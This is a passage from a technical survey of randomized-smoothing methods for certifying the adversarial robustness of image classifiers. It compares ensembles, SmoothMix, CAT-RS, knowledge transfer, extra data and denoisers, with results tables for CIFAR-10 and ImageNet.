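For consistency regularization, the extra copies yield nearly the same ACR as the ensemble because they raise the largest radius that sampling can certify. The single network can then certify 15% of images at radius 2.0, where neither setup with 100,000 copies can certify any. At radii up to 1.75, the ensemble is better by up to about four points. It is therefore the better choice for someone who needs a guarantee at radius 1.0, despite the similar ACR.

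### Stopping early

Horváth and colleagues use two devices to reduce the cost of certification. Adaptive sampling applies when the target radius r is known in advance, so that the only question is whether p_A reaches Φ(r/σ). The procedure draws noisy copies in stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000. After each stage it does one of three things:

1. It certifies the image if the lower confidence bound on p_A reaches the required value.
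2. It gives up if an upper confidence bound falls below that value.
3. Otherwise, it moves on to the next stage with fresh copies.

Any of the four stages could issue a false certificate, so each may use only a quarter of the allowed error probability of 0.001. To compensate, the last stage uses 120,000 copies instead of 100,000. At r = σ = 0.25, certification requires p_A to be at least 0.84. If 100 copies all receive the same label, the lower bound on p_A is 0.92, so many images finish in the first stage. At r = 0.75 with the same σ, the requirement rises to 0.9987, which cannot be established even if 1,000 copies all receive the same label.

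K-consensus reduces the number of networks run for each vote. The networks run in order of accuracy on noisy held-out images, and if the first K agree on a class, the ensemble returns it without running the others. The certificate remains valid because the ensemble with this rule is still a fixed function of the noisy image. For ten consistency-trained ResNet-110 networks at σ = 0.25, K = 5 cuts certification time by a factor of 1.6 with no loss of ACR. K = 2 cuts it by a factor of 3.25 and keeps 81% of the ensemble's ACR gain over one network.

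Together, the two techniques made certification of the ten-network ensemble 67 times faster at r = σ = 0.25 and 12 times faster at r = 1.5 and σ = 0.50. Certifying the ensemble this way takes less time than certifying one network with the standard procedure. Most of the saving comes from adaptive sampling, which also makes certifying a single network up to 34 times faster. Adaptive sampling only tests whether an input can be certified at one chosen radius, so it cannot be used to compute an ACR.

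### SWEEN and learned weights

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2020) had earlier proposed SWEEN in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling*. SWEEN takes a weighted average of several networks' softmax probabilities, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The networks stay frozen while gradient descent fits the weights by minimizing cross-entropy on noisy images. This problem is convex and has only a few unknowns, and solving it took about 90 seconds.

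For the soft smoothed classifier, smoothing the weighted average gives the same result as averaging the smoothed networks. The hard smoothed classifier benefits from the averaging because this equivalence does not hold for votes. Liu, Feng and colleagues also prove that, with enough randomly drawn networks, the best weighted ensemble comes within ε of the best possible mixture. The number of networks grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes 16 times as many, and the theorem gives little information about ensembles of three or six.

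In CIFAR-10 experiments with Gaussian training at σ = 0.50, an ensemble of six networks with 20 to 110 layers reached an ACR of 0.680, against 0.574 for the best single network. An ensemble of eight ResNet-110 networks that differed only in their random seeds did about as well, with 0.691 against 0.581 for a single network, so ensembles do not need different architectures to improve ACR.

Learned weights do not seem to improve on equal weights. When Horváth and colleagues fitted weights for their ten Gaussian-trained networks at σ = 0.25, the ACR was 0.538, compared with 0.541 for equal weights. Weights should matter more when some members are much worse than others.

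SWEEN's strongest evidence of efficiency comes from training with MACER, which is slow. Three small networks took 33.9 hours to train and together reached an ACR of 0.727 at σ = 0.50, while a single ResNet-110 took 49.4 hours and is listed at 0.726. Zhai and colleagues originally reported the 0.726, which fell on the full test set, so the two ACRs may have been measured on different images.

Horváth and colleagues chose not to compare their results with SWEEN's. They argue that SWEEN does not account for sampling confidence and multiple testing, and so describes average robustness instead of certifying individual images. But Liu, Feng and colleagues state that they certified all their results with the standard procedure, at its usual error probability. Since a weighted ensemble with fixed weights is an ordinary base classifier, the objection does not seem to apply to those results.

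SWEEN has its own early-stopping rule, which runs the networks in order of weight and stops when the leading class is sufficiently certain. For the six-network ensemble, this cut evaluations by 59% and lowered the ACR by 0.013 at σ = 0.25. At σ = 1.00, it cut evaluations by 28% and lowered the ACR by 0.002.

### Training the members to differ

Separately trained networks differ only by chance. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, train them to differ. Let m be the ensemble's average margin at an image, now measured in probabilities, and let ∇m be its gradient with respect to the image. Moving the image a distance r lowers m by at most r‖∇m‖ + βr², where β limits how fast each class's gradient can change. The prediction is therefore safe within r if

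r‖∇m‖ + βr² ≤ m.

A matching necessary condition replaces +βr² with −βr². Both conditions are easier to satisfy when the average margin is large and the average gradient is short. The average gradient is shorter when the individual gradients point in different directions.

Gradient diversity is closely related to the variance argument. If the margins are linear in the noise, the correlation ρ between two networks' noise errors equals the cosine of the angle between their gradients, so diverse gradients give a low ρ.

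The conditions are too coarse to explain the results at large radii. For smoothed networks, Yang and colleagues prove that β is at most 2/σ², which is 8 at σ = 0.5. Since m cannot exceed 1, the sufficient condition with this β fails for every r above 0.35, while the standard certificate can certify radii up to 1.9. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and justify the training method by its results.

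Diversity-regularized training (DRT) adds two terms to the loss for each pair of networks that both classify the noisy image correctly. One is the length of the sum of their margin gradients, and the other is the negative of the sum of their margins. With three networks on CIFAR-10, the certified accuracies in percent, at the best of three noise levels for each radius, are:

| Base classifier | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
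|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, Gaussian | 78.9 | 47.4 | 23.1 | 13.6 | 7.3 |
| Plain average of three | 80.8 | 53.6 | 29.2 | 15.9 | 8.9 |
| Average of three with DRT | 81.5 | 57.9 | 34.2 | 24.9 | 16.4 |
| One network, SmoothAdv | 68.9 | 54.4 | 34.8 | 21.9 | 15.7 |
| Plain average of three | 71.8 | 57.8 | 36.2 | 24.2 | 16.0 |
| Average of three with DRT | 72.6 | 60.2 | 39.5 | 30.3 | 20.3 |

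Yang and colleagues call the benefit of plain ensembles negligible, usually less than 2%, but their own results for Gaussian training show gains of six points at radii 0.5 and 1.0, consistent with Horváth and colleagues' findings. DRT adds most at radius 1.5 and beyond, where the gradient term accounts for most of the gain.

On ImageNet with Gaussian training, DRT lowers the ensemble's clean accuracy from 58% to 52% and raises its certified accuracy at radius 3.0 from 14% to 18%. Raising the noise level produces a similar trade-off, so these results are weaker evidence for DRT than those on CIFAR-10.

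Yang and colleagues also tested a max-margin ensemble, which returns the prediction of whichever network has the largest gap between its top two class scores on the noisy copy of the input. It performed about as well as averaging.

### Mixing training methods

Horváth and colleagues also combined networks from different training methods. At σ = 0.25, an ensemble of one SmoothAdv network and one consistency-trained network had an ACR of 0.572, compared with 0.546 for the better network alone. Adding a MACER network lowered the ACR to 0.567. They concluded that mixed ensembles gain less than uniform ones, but their uniform ensembles had ten members, while these mixed ensembles had two or three.

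Liu, Hoang and colleagues, who introduced AdvMacer, dispute this conclusion in the same 2023 paper. They extend the variance argument to networks with different variances and point out that a mixture does better if networks from different methods have less correlated errors. In their experiments on 500 CIFAR-10 images, the results depend on the partners:

| Base classifier | ACR, σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
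|---|---|---|---|
| One AdvMacer | 0.554 | 0.742 | 0.794 |
| Three AdvMacer | 0.583 | 0.772 | 0.805 |
| One AdvMacer, two SmoothAdv | 0.572 | 0.783 | 0.810 |
| One AdvMacer, two MACER | 0.570 | 0.723 | 0.760 |

The mixture with SmoothAdv leads at two noise levels, but the differences are too small to mean much on 500 images. The mixture with MACER has a lower ACR than AdvMacer alone at those levels, so an ensemble can be worse than its best member. Liu, Hoang and colleagues suggest that this could happen if the covariance between networks exceeded the largest variance of any single network, but a covariance can't exceed the largest variance. A more likely cause is that the MACER networks have smaller or less stable margins on many images, which lowers the average.

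They also derive the best weights for two networks. If the margins have variances V₁ and V₂ and covariance C, the variance of the weighted average is smallest when the first network has weight

w₁ = (V₂ − C)/(V₁ + V₂ − 2C),

provided this lies between 0 and 1. (The solution printed in the paper has the sign of C reversed.) For each image, they estimate these quantities from ten noisy copies and ten versions of each network with slightly perturbed weights, which stand in for different random seeds.

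At σ = 0.25, two AdvMacer networks reached an ACR of 0.576 with these weights and 0.572 with equal weights, but using these weights raised certification time from 18 to 26 seconds per image. Three equally weighted networks reach 0.583 and would take about as long to certify, but the third network also has to be trained.

Weights that depend on the image create a problem for the guarantee. The modest increase in time implies that the method computes them once per image rather than for every noisy copy. The certificate then covers an ensemble that always uses the weights computed for x, but an attacked image would get its own weights. Mangal and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that a related certificate, for ensembles that pass an image from one certified network to the next, is unsound.

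### Gain for the compute spent

The timings of Horváth and colleagues, all on the same type of graphics card, allow a direct comparison at σ = 0.50. Certification hours are for 500 CIFAR-10 images under the standard procedure:

| Training | Networks | ACR | Clean accuracy (%) | Training hours | Certification hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 ResNet-110 | 0.535 | 65.8 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Gaussian | 5 ResNet-20 | 0.615 | 67.6 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
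| Gaussian | 10 ResNet-110 | 0.648 | 69.0 | 17 | 41 |
| Consistency | 1 ResNet-20 | 0.691 | 62.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Consistency | 1 ResNet-110 | 0.708 | 63.2 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Consistency | 5 ResNet-20 | 0.723 | 62.2 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Consistency | 10 ResNet-110 | 0.756 | 65.0 | 33 | 41 |
| SmoothAdv | 1 ResNet-110 | 0.707 | 52.6 | 28 | 4.1 |
| SmoothAdv | 10 ResNet-110 | 0.730 | 52.4 | 275 | 41 |

Changing the loss takes much less compute than adding networks. One small consistency-trained network has a higher ACR than an ensemble of ten large Gaussian-trained networks, with about a twentieth of the training time and a fiftieth of the certification time. The Gaussian ensemble is still better in clean accuracy and at small radii. With a good loss, several small networks are a better use of a fixed compute budget than one large network. Going from five small networks to ten large ones raises ACR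 by another 0.033 but takes about ten times the compute.

Later work mostly kept the averaging and tried to reduce the computation it requires. A 2023 survey, *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, identifies the computation needed to run every member as the main drawback of ensembles. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022) computes p_A exactly, without sampling, for ensembles of decision stumps, which are classifiers that each test a single feature. This raised the ACR by 33% over certification with 100,000 copies, but the calculation does not extend to deep networks. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reports that ensembles also improve certified accuracy and ACR for its method, which smooths two lower-dimensional versions of each image.

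Fang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *On Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, use one network with five output branches, called heads. The heads share most of the layers, so a noisy copy passes through those only once, and a penalty pushes the heads' weights to be orthogonal. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.00, they report:

| Training | Base classifier | ACR | Training hours | Certification seconds per image |
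|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | One network | 0.532 | 1.7 | 17 |
| Gaussian | Five networks | 0.601 | 8.3 | 91 |
| Gaussian | Five heads | 0.656 | 6.5 | 30 |
| Consistency | One network | 0.778 | 3.3 | 17 |
| Consistency | Five networks | 0.809 | 16.3 | 91 |
| Consistency | Five heads | 0.830 | 6.4 | 30 |

The heads outperform five separate networks in a third of the certification time, but the two ensembles were also trained differently. Each head sets the example weights for the next one, with full weight for images that have a low average loss under noise and less for the others. When Fang and colleagues trained five separate networks this way with Gaussian noise, the ACR rose from 0.601 to 0.675, which is higher than with five heads. Much of the improvement therefore comes from giving hard examples less weight.

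## Training easy and hard examples differently (2021–2023)

Fang and colleagues give hard images less weight but use the same loss function for every image. Jeong and Shin, who introduced consistency regularization, later worked with other colleagues on two methods whose loss depends on how well the network already classifies an image under noise. SmoothMix (2021) lowers the confidence required of the network at points between an image and an adversarial version of it. CAT-RS (2023) uses one loss for images that are hard for the network and adds a second for those that are easy.

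Both methods are motivated by a network's limited capacity. Training the network to classify one image correctly on nearly every noisy copy can reduce its accuracy on other images, so holding every image to the same standard of robustness may waste capacity on images it can't classify robustly. Setting a lower standard for hard images requires a measure of difficulty. For a smoothed classifier, p_A can be that measure, and estimating it from a few noisy copies takes little compute.

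### SmoothMix: a softer label toward an adversarial point

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021), in *SmoothMix*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network smoothed at σ = 0.5 and recorded the average share of votes, in percent, at increasing attack distances:

| Attack distance | Correct class | Strongest wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.4 | 24.2 |
| 2 | 24.3 | 59.5 |
| 3 | 14.2 | 71.8 |
| 5 | 10.7 | 82.0 |

On images attacked at distance 5, the smoothed classifier is more confident in a wrong class than it was in the right class on the unperturbed images. Some of the attacked images look like another class, but others have only lost features of their own class, so high confidence in another class is unjustified for them.

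Confidence in a wrong class near an image can limit the image's certified radius. If the classifier returns different classes at two points, the certified balls around them cannot overlap, so their radii add up to at most the distance between the points. At σ = 0.5 no certified radius exceeds 1.9, so this limit matters only for points less than 3.8 apart.

SmoothMix trains the network to be less confident on the way to the adversarial point. For an image x with correct class y, one of C classes, a training step goes as follows:

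1. Draw m noise vectors ε₁, …, ε_m and a mixing ratio t, uniformly between 0 and 0.5.
2. Average the softmax outputs on the m noisy copies of x. This gives F̂(x).
3. Starting from x, take T steps of length α, each in the direction that most increases −log F̂_y. Unlike SmoothAdv's attack, this one has no fixed radius. Call the end point x̃.
4. Mix the two images: x_mix = (1 − t)x + t x̃.
5. Mix the current prediction with equal probabilities for all classes: y_mix = (1 − t)F̂(x) + t/C.
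6. Adjust the weights to lower the loss

L = (1/m) Σ_i [ −log F_y(x + ε_i) − η Σ_c y_mix,c log F_c(x_mix + ε_i) ].

The first term is the Gaussian training loss, and the second, weighted by η, is the cross-entropy between the softened label and the output at the mixed image.

Suppose there are ten classes and F̂(x) gives the correct class a probability of 0.90. The target for that class is then 0.74 at t = 0.2 and 0.50 at t = 0.5. Since the softening adds the same amount to every class, the correct class keeps the highest target up to the midpoint. If F̂(x) gives the correct class only 0.40, its target at the midpoint is 0.25. The network therefore has to stay more confident around easy images than around hard ones. If F̂(x) gives a wrong class the highest probability, so does the softened label, and only the first term corrects the error. Consistency regularization has the same weakness.

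Jeong, Park and colleagues stop at the midpoint because x̃ sometimes still shows the original class. On CIFAR-10 they set the total attack length, αT, to 8σ, so the mixed images lie at most 4σ from x, just beyond the 3.8σ that can be certified with the standard budget. The softened labels therefore cover roughly the range in which a certificate is possible.

An optional variant replaces the clean image in the loss with the point the attack reaches after its first step. This adds a mild form of SmoothAdv with almost no extra computation, because the attack already computes that point.

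### CAT-RS: separate losses for low and high accuracy under noise

Jeong, Kim and Shin (2023), in *Confidence-Aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, estimate each image's difficulty at every training step. They draw M noisy copies of the image, usually four, and compute p̂, the share that the base classifier gets right.

When p̂ is low, they argue, some of the copies may be too noisy to recognize. The network could learn these only by memorizing the noise, so it may be better off misclassifying them. CAT-RS therefore sorts the copies by cross-entropy and trains on the K easiest:

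L_low = (1/M) Σ_{i=1}^{K} (i-th smallest cross-entropy).

CAT-RS draws K from the binomial distribution with M trials and success probability p̂, so on average K equals the number of correctly classified copies. If the draw is 0, CAT-RS uses 1 instead. Without this minimum, an untrained network could reach zero loss by misclassifying every copy.

When p̂ is close to 1, the difficulty is that training rarely meets a copy the network gets wrong. At p_A = 0.999, four copies per epoch over 150 epochs contain 0.6 wrong ones on average. CAT-RS searches for such copies with an attack. It shifts each noise vector ε_i by its own perturbation δ_i, no longer than an attack radius ρ, and trains on the worst result:

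L_high = max_i max_{‖δ_i‖ ≤ ρ} KL(ŷ ‖ F(x + ε_i + δ_i)).

The target ŷ is a soft label for the image. It gives the fraction of 10,000 noisy copies that a second network, trained with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25, assigns to each class, so a harder image gets a less confident target. After the attack, CAT-RS rescales each noise vector to restore its original mean and standard deviation.

Unlike SmoothAdv, CAT-RS perturbs each noisy copy of an image separately. This gives the attack more freedom than a real attacker has, but CAT-RS does this mostly on images that the network already classifies well.

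The full loss is

L = L_low + λ · 1{K = M} · L_high.

The last factor, the masking rule, turns on the worst-case loss only when K equals M, in which case L_low also uses every copy.

Suppose the network gives the correct class probabilities of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.10 on four noisy copies. The first three copies are right, so p̂ is 0.75. The draw of K then decides what the network trains on:

| K | Probability | Copies used in L_low | L_low | Worst-case loss |
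|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32% | All four | 0.77 | On |
| 3 | 42% | 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.20 | Off |
| 2 | 21% | 0.95, 0.80 | 0.07 | Off |
| 0 or 1 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.01 | Off |

The network trains on the misclassified copy in only about a third of such cases. If all four copies are classified correctly, K is always 4 and the worst-case loss always applies. If all four are misclassified, the network trains only on the easiest one.

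The share of steps in which the worst-case loss applies to an image rises gradually with p_A. Averaged over the random copies and the draw of K, it is 17% at p_A = 0.5, 75% at p_A = 0.9 and 97% at p_A = 0.99.

### Certified accuracy and cost

On the full CIFAR-10 test set, the two papers report these certified accuracies in percent:

| σ | Training | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
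| 0.25 | SmoothMix | 0.553 | 77.1 | 57.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | SmoothMix, one-step variant | 0.548 | 74.2 | 57.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | CAT-RS | 0.562 | 76.3 | 58.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | SmoothMix | 0.715 | 65.0 | 49.2 | 34.5 | 23.5 | 0 |
| 0.50 | SmoothMix, one-step variant | 0.737 | 61.8 | 49.5 | 37.2 | 25.7 | 0 |
| 0.50 | CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 0 |
| 1.00 | SmoothMix | 0.725 | 47.1 | 37.5 | 28.7 | 21.3 | 15.5 |
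| 1.00 | SmoothMix, one-step variant | 0.773 | 45.1 | 37.5 | 30.2 | 23.4 | 17.2 |
| 1.00 | CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2 | 37.2 | 31.0 | 24.9 | 19.3 |

Without the extra step, SmoothMix is no better than consistency regularization, which has ACRs of 0.552, 0.720 and 0.756. SmoothMix's higher ACRs at σ = 0.50 and 1.00 therefore depend on that step, which comes from SmoothAdv.

CAT-RS has the highest ACR in the table at every noise level, and at σ = 0.50 it beats the one-step variant of SmoothMix at every radius. Over five random seeds at that noise level, Jeong, Kim and Shin measured a mean ACR of 0.753 (standard deviation 0.003) for CAT-RS and 0.736 (standard deviation 0.006) for SmoothMix, so variation between seeds is unlikely to explain the lead.

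At σ = 1.00 the lead is smaller than the paper suggests. The text describes SmoothMix as the previous best, with 0.773, but the paper's table lists 0.790 for SmoothAdv. The table also omits SmoothAdv with the consistency penalty, which had already reached 0.816, though with a clean accuracy of 41.7%.

On 500 ImageNet images, the results were:

| σ | Training | ACR | Radius 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
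| 0.50 | SmoothMix | 0.846 | 55 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | SmoothMix | 1.047 | 40 | 34 | 26 | 20 |
| 1.00 | CAT-RS | 1.071 | 44 | 35 | 27 | 20 |

SmoothMix is barely ahead of SmoothAdv, which has ACRs of 0.825 and 1.040. At σ = 1.00, CAT-RS matches the 44% clean accuracy of Gaussian training, while SmoothAdv and SmoothMix are four points lower. To save time, Jeong, Kim and Shin used two noisy copies and one attack step here. They also drew K using the soft label's probability for the correct class instead of p̂, because an untrained network classifies only about one noisy copy in a thousand correctly.

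The evidence for treating examples differently is stronger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and the same image size as CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.50, Gaussian training reaches 36.5% clean accuracy and an ACR of 0.259. Consistency regularization lowers clean accuracy to 24.3%, while CAT-RS keeps it at 35.8% and raises the ACR to 0.368. SmoothAdv, which applies the same loss to every image, also maintains clean accuracy, at 36.7%, but its ACR is lower than that of CAT-RS, at 0.342.

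Jeong, Kim and Shin also tested the networks on CIFAR-10 images with 15 common corruptions such as fog, snow and blur. At σ = 0.25, CAT-RS had a mean accuracy of 70.1%, against 68.8% for MACER and 64.4% for Gaussian training. They attribute the improvement to the example-dependent loss, since SmoothAdv also uses attacks in training but did not improve on Gaussian training. The test used only 100 images for each corruption and severity, so the small lead over MACER is uncertain.

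Jeong, Kim and Shin timed training on CIFAR-10 with a single Titan X card and list the ACR at σ = 0.25:

| Training | Noisy copies | Hours | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 4.6 | 0.424 |
| Consistency | 2 | 8.7 | 0.552 |
| SmoothMix | 2 | 12.5 | 0.553 |
| SmoothMix | 4 | 33.3 | 0.558 |
| SmoothAdv | 4 | 23.1 | 0.544 |
| CAT-RS | 4 | 25.3 | 0.562 |

CAT-RS takes almost three times as long to train as consistency regularization, for a gain of 0.010. Its 25.3 hours probably leave out the time to compute the soft labels, since the paper attributes the extra time only to the attack and the additional copies. Computing the labels from 10,000 copies of each of the 50,000 training images would take about 21 hours at the certification speed that Cohen and colleagues reported, although one set of labels can serve several training runs.

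### Which parts of the losses matter

Jeong, Park and colleagues tested SmoothMix's components on MNIST at σ = 1.00, where Gaussian training has an ACR of 1.620. Restricting the attack to a radius of 2 gave an ACR of 1.723, which rose to 1.751 at a radius of 4, 1.778 at 6, 1.788 at 8 and 1.789 with no limit. Distant adversarial points therefore help, but a limit of 8 is effectively no limit, because the attack takes eight steps of length 1. Taking one step of length 8 instead lowered the ACR only slightly, so most of the attack's computation is avoidable. They call SmoothMix a proof of concept that addresses only over-confidence.

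For CAT-RS, Jeong, Kim and Shin trained small 20-layer networks at σ = 0.50 with parts of the loss removed. They certified 1,000 CIFAR-10 images:

| Loss | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.523 | 66.2 | 42.9 | 21.3 | 7.9 |
| L_low only | 0.508 | 67.0 | 41.9 | 20.4 | 7.6 |
| L_high only | 0.685 | 55.2 | 44.0 | 34.8 | 26.5 |
| Gaussian and L_high, no mask | 0.694 | 62.4 | 48.1 | 34.4 | 22.5 |
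| L_low and L_high, no mask | 0.706 | 59.7 | 48.2 | 35.5 | 23.6 |
| L_low and L_high, with mask | 0.710 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 36.2 | 25.3 |

Adding the worst-case loss to Gaussian training produces about 90% of the total gain in ACR. Restricting L_low to the easier copies and masking L_high, the two parts that treat images differently, together add 0.016 to ACR.

They also lower clean accuracy by almost five points, although Jeong, Kim and Shin describe the method as maximizing the radii of easy images while reducing the risk to accuracy on hard ones. In this experiment, it appears to have traded accuracy on some hard images for larger radii elsewhere. A single run on 1,000 images can mislead, but Sun and colleagues later argued more broadly that such methods raise the ACR by sacrificing accuracy on hard inputs.

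The paper acknowledges a trade-off. By design, training does not push hard images toward a large radius, and increasing λ or the number of noisy copies lowers clean accuracy. On MNIST at σ = 1.00, raising λ from 0.25 to 4 increased certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 45.3% to 48.4% but reduced clean accuracy from 94.9% to 87.2%.

The soft labels contribute little. Replacing ŷ with the true label lowered the ACR from 0.710 to 0.701. This simpler version needs no second network, which saves the hours spent computing that network's votes.

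### Copying robustness from a trained network

Soft labels can also replace the expensive loss altogether. In *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati train a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a teacher that has already had robust training. Each step runs one noisy copy of each image through both networks and lowers the distance between their softmax outputs:

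L = ‖F_teacher(x + ε) − F_student(x + ε)‖₂.

The loss uses no labels and no attack. The student's target is high on copies that are easy for the teacher and low on those that are hard for it, so the student learns the same balance as the teacher.

The student's and teacher's probabilities for the correct class can differ by no more than the distance between their outputs. If the teacher's probability for that class averages 0.95 over the noise and the distance averages 0.03, the student's probability averages at least 0.92.

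Vaishnavi and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network with SmoothMix on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, which took 19.0 hours and gave an ACR of 0.550. They then used it as the teacher for three newer architectures:

| Student | ACR, SmoothMix | ACR, transfer | Hours, SmoothMix | Hours, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt29 | 0.516 | 0.558 | 45.2 | 4.8 |
| DLA | 0.551 | 0.554 | 35.6 | 3.5 |
| RegNetX | 0.538 | 0.564 | 15.4 | 3.4 |

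Transfer was eight times faster on average and took only slightly longer than Gaussian training. It cut total training time for the three networks from 96.2 hours to 11.7, a reduction of 88%, or 68% counting the teacher's training.

Some of the students' advantage in ACR comes from their training schedule, which had more epochs and smaller batches. With the same schedule, SmoothMix's ACR rose by about 0.01, and DLA reached 0.559, more than with transfer. The schedule helped Gaussian training more, giving the 110-layer network an ACR of 0.486 and 81.4% clean accuracy, compared with the 0.424 and 76.6% that most papers use as their baseline. Comparisons with that baseline therefore exaggerate what the newer losses contribute at this noise level.

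If no teacher is available, a small network can be trained first to serve as one. Training a 20-layer SmoothMix teacher and then a 110-layer student took 10.1 hours in total, and the student reached an ACR of 0.540. Training the 110-layer network directly took 19.0 hours and gave an ACR of 0.550.

On ImageNet, this shortcut kept the student near its teacher's level and did worse than training without a teacher. At σ = 0.50, an 18-layer SmoothMix teacher with an ACR of 0.653 produced a 50-layer student with 0.661, while training the 50-layer network directly gave 0.799 with SmoothMix and 0.733 with plain Gaussian training. The paper accurately describes the students as comparable to their teachers, so transfer makes sense when a strong teacher is already available.

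### Protecting the worst class

*Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) aims to raise certified accuracy for the class where it is lowest, by adding a penalty to training on noisy images. Mohapatra and colleagues had already measured the imbalance in certified accuracy between classes on CIFAR-10.

The method's evaluation on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, is a weak test of this aim. It certifies only 50 test images from the class that did worst under the original base model, so the sampling error can be as large as seven percentage points. A class chosen for its poor results will also tend to look better under the next model by chance, and a different class may be the worst under that model.

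## Extra data, pretrained networks and denoisers (2019–2026)

Most of the CIFAR-10 networks described so far were trained on the same 50,000 labeled images, and the usual 110-layer network has only about 1.7 million parameters. Keeping data and size fixed makes losses easier to compare, but more data and larger networks can also raise p_A. On ImageNet, they have raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 more than any change of loss has.

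### Self-training on unlabeled images

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon and colleagues reason that robustness requires a network to give the same answer at nearby points, which it can practice on images without labels. Their method has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labeled images.
2. Use this network to guess labels for the unlabeled images. These guesses are called pseudo-labels.
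3. Train a new network on both sets with a loss that promotes robustness. For smoothing, this is stability training at σ = 0.25.

They took 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 comes from. They used a classifier to select the 50,000 most suitable images for each class and excluded any that were close to a test image.

The extra images raised certified accuracy by three to five points over the same network trained with the same settings on CIFAR-10 alone. At radius 0.435, for example, it rose from 58.6% to 63.8%. Clean accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.7%. Carmon and colleagues report a lead of ten points over earlier work, so about half of it came from their architecture, settings and loss.

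The benefit came from the images much more than from their labels. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, replacing the pseudo-labels with true labels added at most one point. On CIFAR-10, training with 8,000 labels plus the unlabeled images beat training on all 50,000 labels alone. Adding more unlabeled images had diminishing returns, with 100,000 giving about half the gain of 500,000.

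A simple model shows why imperfect labels can suffice. Each input is y·μ plus Gaussian noise, where the class y is +1 or −1, and a linear classifier estimates the direction of μ by averaging label times input. Wrong pseudo-labels shrink the part of this average along μ, to a third if two thirds of the labels are right, but its direction stays the same, and the noise averages out as the number of images grows. Carmon and colleagues prove that in this model the additional examples needed for robustness can all be unlabeled. Their proof concerns small changes to every coordinate, not L2 perturbations.

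### More data for SmoothAdv

Salman and colleagues added the same unlabeled images to SmoothAdv. They also tried pre-training smoothed networks on ImageNet before fine-tuning them on CIFAR-10. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, for the best network at each radius:

| Training | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | 73 | 58 | 48 | 38 | 29 | 18 |
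| With ImageNet pre-training | 80 | 62 | 52 | 38 | 30 | 19 |
| With unlabeled images | 80 | 63 | 52 | 40 | 29 | 19 |
| With both | 81 | 63 | 52 | 37 | 29 | 18 |

Either source of data adds seven points at radius 0.25, and using both adds only one more. At radius 1.0 and above, the differences are at most two points, which could come from choosing the best of many networks.

One likely reason is the amount of noise each radius needs. Light noise is enough for a radius of 0.25, so networks trained with it resemble ordinary classifiers and make errors that more examples can correct. Larger radii need heavier noise, and extra training data cannot restore the detail that this noise removes from a 32 × 32 image. Training with noise also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, which leaves less for extra data to fix. The small network could be another limit, but much larger networks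 have since had similar difficulty at radius 1.0.

### Training a denoiser instead of the classifier

For denoised smoothing, Salman and colleagues (2020) trained a denoiser to go in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier, which they left unchanged. The base classifier f is the denoiser followed by the pretrained classifier, and the certificate applies as before.

They compared two losses for the denoiser D. One is the squared error ‖D(x + ε) − x‖². The other, the stability loss, is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output on the denoised image and the class it predicts for the clean image. Its gradient passes through the frozen classifier to the denoiser, so the denoiser learns to preserve what the classifier relies on. On CIFAR-10, the stability loss worked better than squared error.

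The table compares these pipelines with networks of the same architecture trained on noisy images, again at the best noise level for each radius:

| Dataset | Base classifier | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Trained on noise | 62 | 52 | 39 | 29 |
| ImageNet | Denoiser and ordinary classifier | 50 | 33 | 14 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Trained on noise | 59 | 45 | 21 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | Denoiser and ordinary classifier | 56 | 41 | 19 | 13 |

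Salman and colleagues regarded the noise-trained networks as an upper limit for their approach. It held for two years.

### Diffusion models as denoisers

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, a network trained to generate images by removing noise. Its training inputs have the form √α·x + √(1 − α)·ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise and α depends on a time step. Dividing by √α gives x plus noise with standard deviation √((1 − α)/α). Every σ therefore corresponds to a time step, and one pass through the model at that step gives an estimate of the clean image x.

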